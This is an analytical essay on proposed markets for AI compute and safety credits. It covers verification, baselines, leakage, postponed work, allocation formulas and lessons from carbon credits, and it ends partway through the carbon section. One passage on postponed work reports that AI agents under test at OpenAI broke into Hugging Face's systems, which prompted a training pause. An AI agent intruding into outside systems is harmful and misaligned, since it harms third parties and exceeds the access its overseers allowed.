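# Verification and liability in markets for compute and safety credits

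## What compute and safety credits are

Compute is the computation used to train, run and study AI models. Developers measure it in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) or in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training builds a model, and inference runs the finished model to answer users. Both take enormous amounts of compute. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) estimates that a company answering 2.5 billion prompts a day, the paper's figure for OpenAI, uses about 10^27 FLOPs a year on inference alone. Several writers on AI policy have proposed limits on compute, some to slow the development of dangerous systems and others to reduce the electricity that data centres use.

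Applying the same limit to every AI developer costs some of them little and others a great deal. Environmental regulators faced the same problem with pollution, and one of their solutions was to let polluters trade rights to pollute. A compute credit would apply this approach to AI. It is a tradable claim that the seller used one unit less compute than it was entitled or expected to use, which lets the buyer use one unit more. A safety credit is a tradable claim that the seller carried out a defined safety measure, such as an outside test of a model for dangerous abilities, or lowered a defined risk. Both kinds of credit exist only as ideas so far.

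### Allowances, caps and baselines

Under cap-and-trade, a regulator fixes total use for a period and issues allowances up to that total. Each allowance permits its holder to use one unit, and the holder can sell it instead. Anyone who uses more units than their allowances cover pays a penalty. The European Union has run its carbon market this way since 2005. Regulators can auction the allowances or give them away. That choice determines who bears the cost, but neither it nor later trading changes the total.

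In a baseline-and-credit scheme, an administrator estimates how much the seller would have used without the scheme and issues a credit for every unit by which actual use falls below that baseline. Bornstein and Bedi point out that the supply of these credits has no ceiling, because each new company that stays under its baseline earns more of them, and that total use in a growing industry can therefore keep rising while every participant complies.

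The two designs also need different evidence. An inspector can check that a developer has kept within its allowances by finding out how much compute it used. Checking a baseline credit also requires knowing how much the developer would otherwise have used, which cannot be measured.

Suppose two developers, S (the seller) and B (the buyer), each hold credits for 100 units of compute a year. Without limits, S would use 100 units and B would use 130, so B buys credits for the extra 30 from S. If S then cuts its use to 70 and B uses 130, the trade works as intended. B gets its larger project, S gets the money, and total use is 200, the amount the regulator allowed. But if S reports 70 and keeps using 100, total use is 230, the same as with no cap, while the official record still shows 200.

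B loses nothing by this. Someone who rents a chip for an hour finds out immediately if the chip is missing, because the program will not run. But a compute credit gives its buyer permission to run its own chips, and that permission is equally useful whether or not the seller switched anything off. Buyers therefore have no reason to complain about a false credit unless the rules of the scheme give them one, for instance by making B liable for it.

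### What has been proposed

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, published in February 2026 by Joel Christoph, whom the World Economic Forum lists as a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, describes a scheme of tradable permits for the riskiest AI training. A regulator first decides which training runs count as high-stakes, using the amount of compute and related signs of capability. It then caps the compute available for those runs in a given period. Developers obtain permits and may trade them. The number of permits a run requires also depends on a risk multiplier, so developers with stronger safeguards need fewer permits for the same amount of compute. This makes the scheme similar to a safety credit, since developers can reduce their permit bill through protective work.

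Christoph wants to turn safety from a public-relations claim into a cost that firms can reduce by spending on evaluation and security. Christoph also wants to raise money through permit auctions, which could pay for auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them.

Christoph relies on random audits and escalating penalties for enforcement. His stated aim is to make compliance cheaper than evasion without watching every run as it happens. How well that would work depends on the audit rate and the size of the penalty, neither of which he gives. If auditors examine one report in ten and always recognise a false one, cheating becomes unprofitable only when the penalty exceeds ten times the gain. If they sometimes miss a false report, the penalty has to be larger still. Christoph is optimistic about detection because cloud companies already meter and bill compute by the chip-hour,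 which he likens to measuring carbon at a smokestack. The comparison holds for a developer that rents from an independent provider, but it is weaker for one that owns its data centres and so measures its own use.

Bornstein, an independent researcher, and Bedi, of the University of Central Florida, had published a different scheme a month earlier, which covers only inference. It leaves out training because they fear that a cap on all AI computing would be harsh and would damage research. Each year, a governing body would give free "AI Allowances" to every company above a set size, using a formula that favours efficient computing. Companies could use their allowances, sell them or save them for later years. Bornstein and Bedi want to reduce emissions and to give smaller, more efficient firms income at the expense of large, wasteful ones. The scheme does not target safety, though they expect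 a less concentrated industry to bring some safety benefit.

They also offer a short proof that the scheme reduces computing. Suppose a company uses x FLOPs at a cost of a each, and its model's errors fall in proportion to 1/x^k, where k is a positive constant. The company picks the x that minimizes the sum of errors and costs, which is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). Now suppose there is a market in which the allowance for one FLOP sells at price b. The company could have sold the allowance for each FLOP it uses, so the real cost per FLOP rises from a to a + b. The best choice becomes x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)), which is smaller because a + b is larger than a. With k set to 1 and both a and b at 0.01, the company's use falls from 10 FLOPs to about 7.1.

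The algebra is sound, but the result depends mainly on two premises. The first is that the price b stays above zero. In a real market, it would fall towards zero if the governing body issued more allowances than companies wanted. The second is a constraint the model imposes, that what a company uses plus what it sells cannot exceed what it was allowed. Without that constraint, a company would profit most by computing as before and selling allowances anyway, which is what S does when the total comes to 230. The proof shows that an enforced market would reduce computing, but it doesn't address whether anyone could enforce it.

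A third proposal sets quotas without trading. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and policy scenarios, wants to "pace" AI, meaning to delay when systems of a given capability appear, mainly because of the risk of human extinction or permanent loss of control. *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) offers several ways to do this, one of which would require each leading company to spend a minimum share of its compute on serving outside customers, for example 70%, and another minimum share on safety research whose results and code it publishes, for example 25%. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with wide access inside the companies would check the shares. The group suggests starting the safety share at perhaps 5% and raising it once the rules have been shown to work.

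Unlike a cap, quotas of this kind limit the proportion of compute a company can put to each use, but not the total. A company with 100 units has 5 for improving its models, and if it doubles its chips it has 10. The quotas also don't reward a company for doing more than the minimum. With safety credits, a company that devoted 30% of its compute to published safety research could sell the extra five percentage points as credits to a rival that fell short.

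The same group, AI Futures Project, has accepted trade elsewhere. Its *AI 2040* (July 2026), which it calls primarily a recommendation and not a prediction, describes an international agreement to slow the race towards AI that surpasses humans. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), a survey of ways to share the gains from AI, cites this plan as one in which governments cap the supply of compute and robots, auction permits and let the holders trade them. So the August proposal probably omits trade because the group thought this was more practical for one country to begin quickly, not because it objects to markets as such.

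### Whether a market exists

As of early December 2026, there is no known market in compute or safety credits, and no known pilot or bill would create one. *LLM Harms* (2025), a survey of the risks of language models, described cap-and-trade for FLOPs as a suggestion that still needed pilots. It also repeated a report that Britain's AI Taskforce was testing a "compute registry" for large training runs. A market would need a registry, but a registry alone doesn't limit compute or create anything to sell.

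Newer proposals have moved towards measurement. The Institute for Progress, an American policy group, published *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* in August 2026. In it, Fist, Khan and colleagues favour setting danger thresholds in advance and giving companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research if they cross one. They are unsure that slowing AI would do more good than harm, and most of their recommendations are for preparation.

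In November, Lifland (2026) argued in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that companies should begin by regularly reporting how they divide their compute, with outside auditors checking the reports. A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026) worked out the idea in detail in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Each company would log its chip-hours, classify each job by whether it makes AI more capable, and publish the result, perhaps every two weeks. They also propose that companies shift compute away from capability research. A summary of the plan, also titled *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), roughly estimates that a 15% cap on such research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (very rapid AI progress driven by AI itself) by a year.

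Neither part of that plan involves selling unused compute. Lifland also still presents audited disclosure as a first step for companies to take. This matters more for a potential market, because a compute credit is a claim that someone used less compute than a stated amount, and the industry has not yet adopted a routine way to show outsiders how much anyone used.

Trade in compute itself does exist, or nearly exists. Some exchanges list chips for rent, and financial firms are preparing compute futures. Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* (May 2026) describes these as contracts, like those for oil, to buy or sell processing power later at a price agreed now. They can protect companies that rent out chips against falling prices and companies that need chips against rising ones. Gupta, in *AI compute has a governance problem*, counts three regulated exchanges that have announced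 competing products. The American derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, asked for public comment in August, which Reuters' *US CFTC seeks comments on compute derivatives amid growing AI demand* called an early step towards rules. In October the contracts planned by two of the largest exchange companies, CME Group and Intercontinental Exchange, were still waiting for approval, according to Hindustan Times' *AI compute is the new oil—and needs a new market*.

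These futures contracts fix the price of computing that will take place, whereas the seller of a credit promises to forgo computing. If B buys a futures contract covering 30 units of chip time, B has settled what it will pay, but nobody has promised to compute less. A successful futures market might even increase total compute, since lenders and builders will finance and build more capacity when they can insure against a fall in price.

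A market for credits needs a standard unit, as a market for computing capacity does. Hindustan Times' *How to turn compute into a financial asset* (June 2026) reports that the Deutsche Börse Cloud Exchange opened in 2014 to trade spare computing capacity and closed in 2016, in part because its founders could not standardise what they were selling.

### How a credit can fail

The most obvious failure is that S, the seller, falsely reported making the reduction. In each of the four other failures, S may be able to show an inspector fully accurate records.

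The reduction may be one that would have happened anyway. Suppose instead that S had lost customers and was going to use only 70 units whatever the rules. It sells its spare 30 to B, and the total is 200. The total would also have been 200 without any scheme, so B's money bought no reduction. If the cap had been in force but trading forbidden, S would have used 70 and B 100, for a total of 170. A reduction is called additional when it would not have happened without the payment, so S's reduction is not additional. Allowances that a holder would never have needed are called surplus allowances, or "hot air". Whether selling them counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the scheme. It is a failure for a regulator who believed that each credit stood for a developer doing less, but not for one who wanted only to keep use at or below 200. Some surplus is intentional in Bornstein and Bedi's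 scheme, which rewards efficient companies by giving them more allowances than they need and letting them sell the remainder.

Companies can also move computing to where the scheme doesn't track it, which economists call leakage. If S runs 70 units in its own data centres and rents another 30 from a provider in a country outside the scheme, the true total is back at 230. Bornstein and Bedi expect companies to relocate if they have to pay for allowances, so they would give allowances away. Christoph worries that a developer could avoid the scheme without going abroad, by splitting one large training run into pieces that each fall below the threshold. Dean and Larsen count the use of outside compute among the evasions that concern them most, because a company can drift into it without anyone deciding to deceive.

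Alternatively, the seller only postpones the work. If S delays a 30-unit project until the following year, after the scheme has lapsed, S uses 70 units and then 130, while B uses 130 in both years. The total is 460, the same as without a limit. Compute differs from most pollutants here, because delay can be the goal for people who want to pace AI. They object to delay that lets progress build up. Lifland warns of a "software overhang", in which rules hold back training runs while researchers keep improving their methods. The improvements accumulate, and capability may jump when the runs go ahead. The AI Futures Project sees a similar danger in its own quotas, since a company could generate large amounts of training data early and save it for later.

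Finally, the seller may sell the same reduction twice. Suppose a third developer, C, also holds 100 units and wants 130, as B does. If S actually cuts to 70 but sells the same 30 units to both B and C, the three use 330 units under a cap of 300. A single registry that numbers every credit and cancels it on use would prevent this, but two schemes with separate registries would have to compare their entries.

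Safety credits can fail in all of these ways. A developer might claim credit for a test it never ran, or for one its own policy already required. It might guard one model closely while moving hazardous work to another, delay a risky project until the credit period ends, or submit the same evaluation to two programmes. It might also do everything the credit describes without reducing the risk. Compute credits can have the same problem. Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm", and S could make a genuine cut of 30 units by giving up its most harmless work.

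## Defining the unit and setting the baseline

Before S can sell B 30 units, the scheme has to define a unit. It could be a FLOP, a chip-hour or a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Running a chip for an hour does a certain amount of arithmetic and uses a certain amount of electricity, but those amounts change as chips and data centres improve every year, so a limit that is strict in one unit may be loose in another.

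### FLOPs, chip-hours and electricity

The FLOP is the unit closest to the computation itself. A limit set in FLOPs stays equally strict when a company buys better chips. Regulators also have some experience with FLOPs. Bornstein and Bedi point out that the European Union's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order both used FLOP counts.

FLOPs are hard to count, however. Outsiders usually estimate them from the number of chips, the hours they ran, their top speed and the fraction of that speed they reached. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that this fraction was between 15% and 35% in the main stage of training for the Chinese models they studied. Across that range, the same chip-hours could count as 150 units or 350. Chips also run faster when they work with less precise numbers, so the scheme would need a rule for how many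 of these less precise operations make one unit.

Chip-hours are easier to check, because cloud companies already bill for them, but a new chip does more computing in an hour than an old one. Suppose S gives up 30 hours on old chips and B adds 30 hours on chips that are twice as fast. The registry balances, but their combined computing has risen by the equivalent of 30 hours on the old chips.

To compare different chips, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, converts them all into an equivalent number of H100s, a common Nvidia chip. A regulator could do the same, though it would have to keep revising the conversion rates, and no single rate suits every kind of work. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November 2026 estimate by Jason Li that the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the capacity for arithmetic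 grew 2.6-fold. Running agents also depends on memory and on communication between chips, which a count of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) leaves out.

Utilities already measure electricity, which is an advantage, and it suits Bornstein and Bedi's goal of cutting emissions. Their allowances are units of power, such as one megawatt. If company i holds A_i allowances and needs E_i watts per FLOP, it may perform A_i/E_i FLOPs. A company that halves its electricity per FLOP can therefore do twice as much computing on the same allowances.

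Recent hardware improvements have been large enough for this to matter. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's data centres drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, a 9.5-fold increase. Its estimated computing power grew about 17-fold. If OpenAI had kept its electricity use constant and replaced its chips at the same pace, its computing power would still have risen by roughly 80%.

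A company can also save electricity without computing less. TechRadar's *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed* reports Nvidia's claim that a data centre loses 20% of its power in cooling, distribution and conversion, and a further 10% to badly configured racks, failures and restarts. If S cut those losses, it could sell the saved electricity as credits. This would help a scheme that aims to cut emissions, but it would not help one that aims to slow AI, for which a chip-hour adjusted for the type of chip would be a better unit.

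Whichever unit the regulator picks, it must also specify whose use counts. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run, while SpaceX rents some of its data centres to Anthropic and Google. If both the owner and the tenant could claim credit for the same idle chip, one reduction would produce two credits. The regulator could avoid this by assigning each chip-hour to the company that decides what the chip does.

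### Which computing to count

Christoph's permits cover large training runs, and Bornstein and Bedi's cover inference. Both leave out a lot.

Denain and Wu estimate the share of AI companies' R&D compute spending that goes to the final training run, the one that produces a released model. Their estimate is 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% for two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest pays for experiments, generating training data and models that are never released. The estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars, but in all three cases a limit on final runs would miss most R&D compute spending. S could cancel a 30-unit training run, sell the credits and use the same 30 units for experiments that make its next run better.

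These are shares of spending. Shares of FLOPs would be different, because experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do while researchers wait between jobs, fix bugs and restart failed jobs. An experiment therefore uses a larger share of a chip-hour limit than of a FLOP limit, so a company that experiments a lot will prefer a FLOP limit.

By Epoch AI's estimate, a limit on inference would have covered about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 and a smaller share the year before. It would also give companies a reason to describe inference as research, while a limit on research would give them a reason to describe research as inference. The AI Futures Project worries that a company could have an outside customer generate training data with its models and send the results back, or could train on its own customers' conversations. The computing would count as service to customers even though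 its output would be used to train the next model. The group proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data.

A limit on all research compute would still apply if companies switched from training runs to experiments, but somebody would have to classify every job. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very hard to tell safety research from capabilities work, because companies know more than regulators do and most projects mix the two. A limit on all computing needs no classification, but it treats a bank's chatbot the same way as an attempt to build a more dangerous model. A narrower scope can target the harm more closely, but it also creates more ways to relabel the work.

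### Why a unit saved for later is worth more

Bornstein and Bedi would let companies save unused allowances for later years, as carbon markets do. But unlike a tonne of carbon dioxide, a unit of compute can achieve more each year, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. The published estimates it collects have error ranges that run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. One common method is to find models that reached the same capability with less and less compute and draw a line through them, but there are usually only a handful of such models. Direct comparisons of this kind in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*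 (2025) gave anything from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of around 10-fold, and the researchers consider the method quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher estimate of 60-fold for matching a capability that some other model already has.

Inference seems to improve more slowly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms improve it about 3-fold a year. This estimate excludes gains from cheaper hardware, and it uses only openly available models to remove the effects of competition on prices.

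If the compute needed for a given task falls by a factor g each year, a unit saved for T years does the work of g^T of today's units. Suppose S may use 100 units in each of two years, and g is 3. Measured in first-year units, if S uses all 100 each year, it does 100 units of work in the first year and 300 in the second, for a total of 400. If it saves 30 units from the first year for the second, it does 70 and then 390, for a total of 460. With g at 10, the totals are 1,100 and 1,370, but the registry shows 200 units in every case.

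But a company that saves its units gives up a year of revenue and may fall behind its rivals. The value of g may also depend on the limit. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that some improvements help large training runs far more than small ones. In one comparison that Epoch AI highlights, the modern transformer design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 FLOPs and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If much of the measured progress comes from training at ever larger scale, a limit that stopped companies scaling up would also slow progress. The evidence is thin, since the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOPs and the researchers extrapolated to 10^23.

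The same result would mean that a saved unit is worth more to a large developer than to a small one. When S sells 30 old units to a bigger rival, the capability those units can produce may rise both because time has passed and because the buyer's training runs are larger.

### How to divide the allowances

Once the unit and scope are settled, the regulator has to decide how many units each company gets. The simplest rule is to give each company a fixed number, whatever it does. The company can sell any units it doesn't use, so it has the full incentive to use less. The regulator also doesn't need to predict anyone's behaviour. But Bornstein and Bedi think equal shares would be unfair to a company like OpenAI, which has hundreds of millions of users and might have to turn some of them away. Unequal fixed shares avoid that problem, provided the regulator can find a basis for them.

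Regulators usually allocate units based on past use, a rule called grandfathering. A company receives A_i = γ × H_i, where H_i is its use in some earlier period and γ is a fraction below one that the regulator lowers over time. If γ is 0.9, S gets 90 units for having used 100. This rule requires only old records and spares existing companies a sudden shock, but new companies get nothing because they have no past use. Bornstein and Bedi also cite research that found grandfathering encourages less investment in efficient technology than other rules do.

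In AI, the choice of base year would matter a great deal. Epoch AI's central estimates put OpenAI's computing power at the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and about 1.7 million two years later. An allocation based on the earlier figure would have covered 6% of the later one. Choosing a more recent year solves this but gives companies a reason to inflate their use during that year. If each FLOP in the base year earns 0.9 allowances a year for five years, and each allowance sells for 0.01, the FLOP brings in 0.045. If it costs 0.01 to run, a company that knows the base year is coming would profit from keeping every chip busy, even on useless work.

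The remaining rule allocates allowances by current output. A company's allocation is A_i = O_i × B × C_i, where O_i is its output, B is a benchmark for how much it should need per unit of output, and C_i is an adjustment the regulator can use to help or penalise particular companies. Bornstein and Bedi prefer this rule. In the steel industry, O would be tonnes of steel and B the carbon dioxide allowed per tonne. California has set benchmarks at 90% of average efficiency, and another approach bases them on the best 10% of producers. A steelmaker that cleans up its process keeps its allowances and can sell the surplus, and it receives more allowances if its output grows.

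For AI, Bornstein and Bedi define output as the number of FLOPs a company uses and the benchmark as watts per FLOP. This rewards a company for using less electricity per FLOP, but it also gives the company more allowances for using more FLOPs.

### What happens when computing earns allowances

The paper proves that the scheme reduces computing, assuming that a company's allocation is fixed. When k is 1 and the running cost a and the allowance price b are both 0.01, computing falls from 10 FLOPs to 7.07. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, applies the paper's model to its recommended allocation rule and assumes that the regulator updates the allocation immediately.

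Let F, the number of FLOPs a company may perform, be θ times its current use x. In Bornstein and Bedi's notation, θ is B × C_i/E_i, so a company that needs exactly the benchmark amount of electricity has a θ of 1 (if C_i is 1), and one that needs a sixth less has a θ of 1.2. The company sells whatever it doesn't use, which is F − x, or (θ − 1)x. It wants to maximize

−1/x^k − ax + b(θ − 1)x

which is the same as

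−1/x^k − (a + b(1 − θ))x.

So the cost of one more FLOP is a + b(1 − θ) instead of a + b, and the company's best choice is

x = (k/(a + b(1 − θ)))^(1/(k+1)),

as long as that cost is above zero. With the same numbers as before, the results are these:

| Allocation | Cost of one more FLOP | FLOPs used |
|---|---|---|
| No scheme | 0.010 | 10.00 |
| Fixed in advance | 0.020 | 7.07 |
| Half of current use (θ = 0.5) | 0.015 | 8.16 |
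| 90% of current use (θ = 0.9) | 0.011 | 9.53 |
| Equal to current use (θ = 1) | 0.010 | 10.00 |
| 120% of current use (θ = 1.2) | 0.008 | 11.18 |

When θ is 1, each FLOP brings in as much allowance as it uses up, and the company behaves as if there were no scheme. When θ is 1.2, each FLOP brings in more than it uses up, so the scheme pays the company to compute more. That can't happen to every company at once, because if they all had allowances to spare, nobody would buy, b would fall to zero and use would return to 10. The result for θ = 1.2 describes an efficient company whose less efficient rivals need its surplus.

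Bornstein and Bedi don't propose immediate updating. Their example is the European Union's two-year rolling average, with 15% adjustments. Such a delay helps only a little. Suppose the allocation is θ times average use over the previous two years, prices stay constant, and the company discounts future money at 10% a year. An extra FLOP uses one allowance today and earns θ/2 of an allowance in each of the next two years, which is worth about 0.87θ of an allowance today. Use is then about 9.4 when θ is 1 and 10.2 when θ is 1.2, so most of the reduction in the original proof is still lost.

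A stricter benchmark also doesn't necessarily reduce FLOPs, because the number a company may use depends on the ratio of B to its own E_i. If both fall by half, the company uses half as much electricity per FLOP but may still use the same number of FLOPs. Bornstein and Bedi nevertheless expect total FLOPs to fall along with B, which they expect to drop each year as companies become more efficient.

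The regulator could instead measure output by something customers receive, such as answers. A company that used fewer FLOPs per answer would keep its allowances and could sell some. But answers differ in length and difficulty much more than tonnes of steel do, and a company could pad its count with trivial ones. Even an honest count would not limit total compute. Bornstein and Bedi note that Google cut its emissions per prompt more than 30-fold, yet rising AI emissions led it to abandon its carbon-neutral policy.

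### Sellers with inflated baselines come first

In a baseline-and-credit scheme, sellers know their own plans better than the administrator who sets their baselines. Suppose the administrator estimates that four developers will each use 100 units, but without the scheme they would use 70, 90, 110 and 130. The estimate is right on average. If joining is voluntary, the developers at 70 and 90 will join and collect a total of 40 credits without changing anything. The other two would have to cut 10 and 30 units before earning any credits, so they stay out. The errors in the administrator's estimates don't cancel, because only those that favour the seller lead to credits.

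Economists call this adverse selection, and trade makes it worse. Developers who gave up nothing to earn their credits can sell them at almost any price above zero. As these sales push the price down, developers who would have to give up valuable work can no longer cover their costs, and a growing share of the credits on sale comes from developers who gave up nothing. Carbon programmes have had the same problem.

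In AI, a shortage of electricity could easily produce inflated baselines. Suppose S, from the earlier example, has enough chips to use its full entitlement of 100 units but only enough electricity to use 75. It cuts its use to 70 and sells 30 credits to B. Only 5 of those credits represent a reduction, because S would have used only 75 units anyway. B uses 130 units, which brings the total to 200, compared with 205 without any scheme.

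Large companies have been short of power in this way. In late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that chip supply was no longer his problem and that he had chips in inventory he couldn't plug in, according to Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Is Sitting on a Pile of Unused GPUs* (2025). In early 2026, Elon Musk predicted that the industry would soon make more chips than it could turn on, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the race to rebuild AI data centers* (2026).

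The most detailed case is Amazon. Singh (2026), in *What are dark GPUs*, relays a Business Insider report, based on internal emails, that Amazon's cloud division expected to receive about $5 billion of Nvidia server racks in August 2026 and around $3 billion every month after that. It was keeping some of them in warehouses until the data centres had power. Amazon called it good practice to hold finished hardware close to where it will be used, and IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On* cautions that the report doesn't establish that all the incoming equipment is idle. The power shortage may last. Singh also cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that American data centre developers will be short of 32 gigawatts, or 34%, through 2028.

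Had these companies been claiming credits, a baseline that counted chips owned would have credited them for equipment in a warehouse. A baseline based on power contracts would be better but still generous. TechRadar reports that an Nvidia executive told reporters a customer who signs for 100 megawatts gets 93 with a bit of luck. If S based its baseline on such a contract, it would get credit for 7 units in every 100 without doing anything. The safest evidence is a recent record of chips that were powered and working, but even that goes out of date when a new power line opens or a large customer leaves.

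Compulsory schemes avoid part of this problem because nobody can stay out, so the administrator's overestimates and underestimates both count. But S still holds 25 surplus allowances that it could never have used, and B can still buy them.

### Work that moves elsewhere

Bornstein and Bedi's prediction that companies would relocate is a guess that nobody has been able to test, since no scheme exists. For an American scheme, there is some reason to think a large move abroad would take time. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which leaves less than a fifth for all other countries.

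Smaller moves would be easier, because a company that rents its hardware can change countries by signing a contract, without building anything. It may not need to change countries at all. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that much of the world's AI compute is not used by the leading developers. If the scheme applied only to developers above a certain size, S could cut its own use and pay a smaller company outside the scheme to do the work. To prevent that, the rules would have to charge S for computing that others do on its behalf, which is harder to verify than computing in its own data centres.

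The free allowances that Bornstein and Bedi propose aren't enough on their own to keep a company at home. Suppose computing costs 0.01 per FLOP at home and 0.012 abroad, and an allowance sells for 0.01. For a company with a fixed free allocation, each FLOP at home then costs 0.02, including the allowance it could have sold. If the company can keep its allowances after leaving, it should do all its computing abroad and sell them all.

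To stop this, the regulator has to tie the free allowances to domestic computing. In the model above, θ must be at least 0.8, which lowers the domestic cost to 0.012. The company then stays and uses 9.1 units, compared with 7.07 under a fixed allocation that it couldn't avoid by leaving. The rule keeps computing in the country by making it cheaper, so it gives up much of the reduction the scheme was meant to achieve. How much to give up depends on how likely companies are to leave, and there is no evidence on that yet.

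### Work that waits

Progress in algorithms also makes postponed work a bigger problem. If S delays a 30-unit project for a year and the compute needed for a given result falls to a third, the project achieves what would have taken 90 units at the original date. S has sold 30 credits and ends up with a more capable model than it would have had without the delay.

A pause at OpenAI illustrates how quickly postponed work can resume. In August 2026, after AI agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Smaller training runs continued, as did other research and product work, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI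 training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August after meeting new safety and security requirements, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI made this pause for safety and sold no credits. But if a market had existed, a developer in the same position could have truthfully reported in mid-August that its largest run was using no compute. A credit issued on that report would have meant nothing by the end of the month. Nor would the report have shown that the developer was using less compute overall, since other projects could have used the chips.

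Measuring use over a year would catch a delay of a few weeks, because the postponed run would still appear in that year's total. The fortnightly reports that Dean and Larsen suggest would help detect changes early, but two weeks would be too short a period for issuing credits.

The timing of a reduction also matters to those who want to slow AI down. The AI Futures Project argues that holding research to a constant share of compute adds most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. The group would rather have that time later, when the risk is greater and more capable models can help with safety research. On this view, 30 units forgone today are worth less than 30 forgone at a more dangerous stage, so a market that lets companies exchange them one for one misprices them.

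### Tighter caps, lower baselines and expiry dates

The most direct response for defenders of a credit market is a tighter cap. In the example where S can power only 75 units, S and B would have used 205 between them, so a cap of 200 requires a cut of only 5. If the regulator instead sets the cap at 175 and gives S 75 units and B 100, B can reach 130 only by buying 30 credits from S. All 30 are real, because S has to cut its use from 75 to 45 to sell them.

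Christoph is encouraged by the European carbon market, where regulators issued too many permits, prices crashed, and the regulators then tightened the cap. Emissions covered by the scheme have since fallen by about 47%, though he doesn't separate the effect of the cap from other causes. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months, so an AI cap that started out too generous could become strict within a year or two without anyone changing it. The difficulty would then be political, because growing companies would press for a higher cap. If they could save allowances, they could still use the surplus from the generous years.

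Where there is no cap, the administrator can set baselines deliberately low. With a baseline of 80 instead of 100, the four developers described earlier would collect 10 empty credits instead of 40, because only the one that was going to use 70 anyway would still earn credits without cutting its use. But a developer that would have used 100 and cuts to 70 now gets only 10 credits for a reduction of 30, so it won't make the cut unless the price of credits is high. Low baselines reduce empty credits but also discourage some real reductions, so they work best when the administrator can distinguish developers that cut their use from those that would have used less anyway, for example by asking for power records.

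If allowances expire at the end of the year, S can't save 30 units until they are three or ten times as useful. But if S can't find a buyer before the deadline, it has no reason to leave a unit unused, and may run low-value work because the allowance is about to expire. A gentler rule would shrink saved units each year in line with algorithmic progress, so 30 saved units would become 10 after 3-fold progress. Nobody could set that rate with confidence, though, since Epoch AI's range of 2-fold to 50-fold would leave anywhere from 15 units to less than one. Expiry is probably the better choice for a scheme meant to limit capability, but there is little reason to stop companies from saving if the aim is to limit electricity use.

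If S has merely postponed a project, an expiry date on the credit does not help. The cap must continue into the following year, so that the project has to fit within S's allowance for that year.

The regulator could also auction allowances instead of giving them away, as Christoph proposes. S knows that it can power only 75 units, so it would have no reason to buy 100 except to speculate on the price. The regulator would not need to estimate what S would do, and S would not start with a surplus to sell. But companies would have to pay for every unit from the beginning, which would give them more reason to leave.

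## How carbon credits came to overstate reductions

Carbon programmes have issued more than five billion credits, so researchers have been able to check how large a reduction many of them represented. A carbon project might be a wind farm, a protected forest or a batch of efficient stoves. Its owner estimates how much greenhouse gas would have reached the atmosphere without the project, subtracts the amount that did, and claims one credit for each tonne of difference. An outside auditor checks the claim, a registry issues the credits, and a buyer uses them to cover its own emissions. If the owner overstated the reduction, the buyer still emits the tonnes covered by the excess credits, just as B still uses 130 units when S has cut nothing.

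### How many credits were real

Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, combined 14 studies covering 2,346 projects. They accepted only studies with a credible comparison, such as similar land outside the project, households that didn't receive a stove, or the same factory before it could earn credits. They then estimated what share of the credits was real:

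share = A × (B − P − L) / C

C is the number of credits. B is the baseline, the emissions that would have occurred without the project. P is the project's emissions, and L is leakage. A ranges from 0, if the owner would have gone ahead without the credits, to 1, if the project depended on them.

The projects had received 972 million credits, and the researchers estimate that 812 million of them represented no reduction. That leaves about one in six. The results vary a great deal by type of project:

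| Project type | Share of credits that were real | What mainly went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wind power, China | None detected | Investors would have built the farms anyway |
| Forest management, United States | None detected | Owners were already cutting less than the baseline |
| Cookstoves | 10.8% | Owners overestimated stove use and fuel savings |
| Destroying SF6, an industrial gas | 16.4% | Factories made more gas in order to destroy it |
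| Preventing deforestation | 24.7% | Owners predicted too much clearing |
| Destroying HFC-23, another industrial gas | 68.3% | Factories made more gas in order to destroy it |

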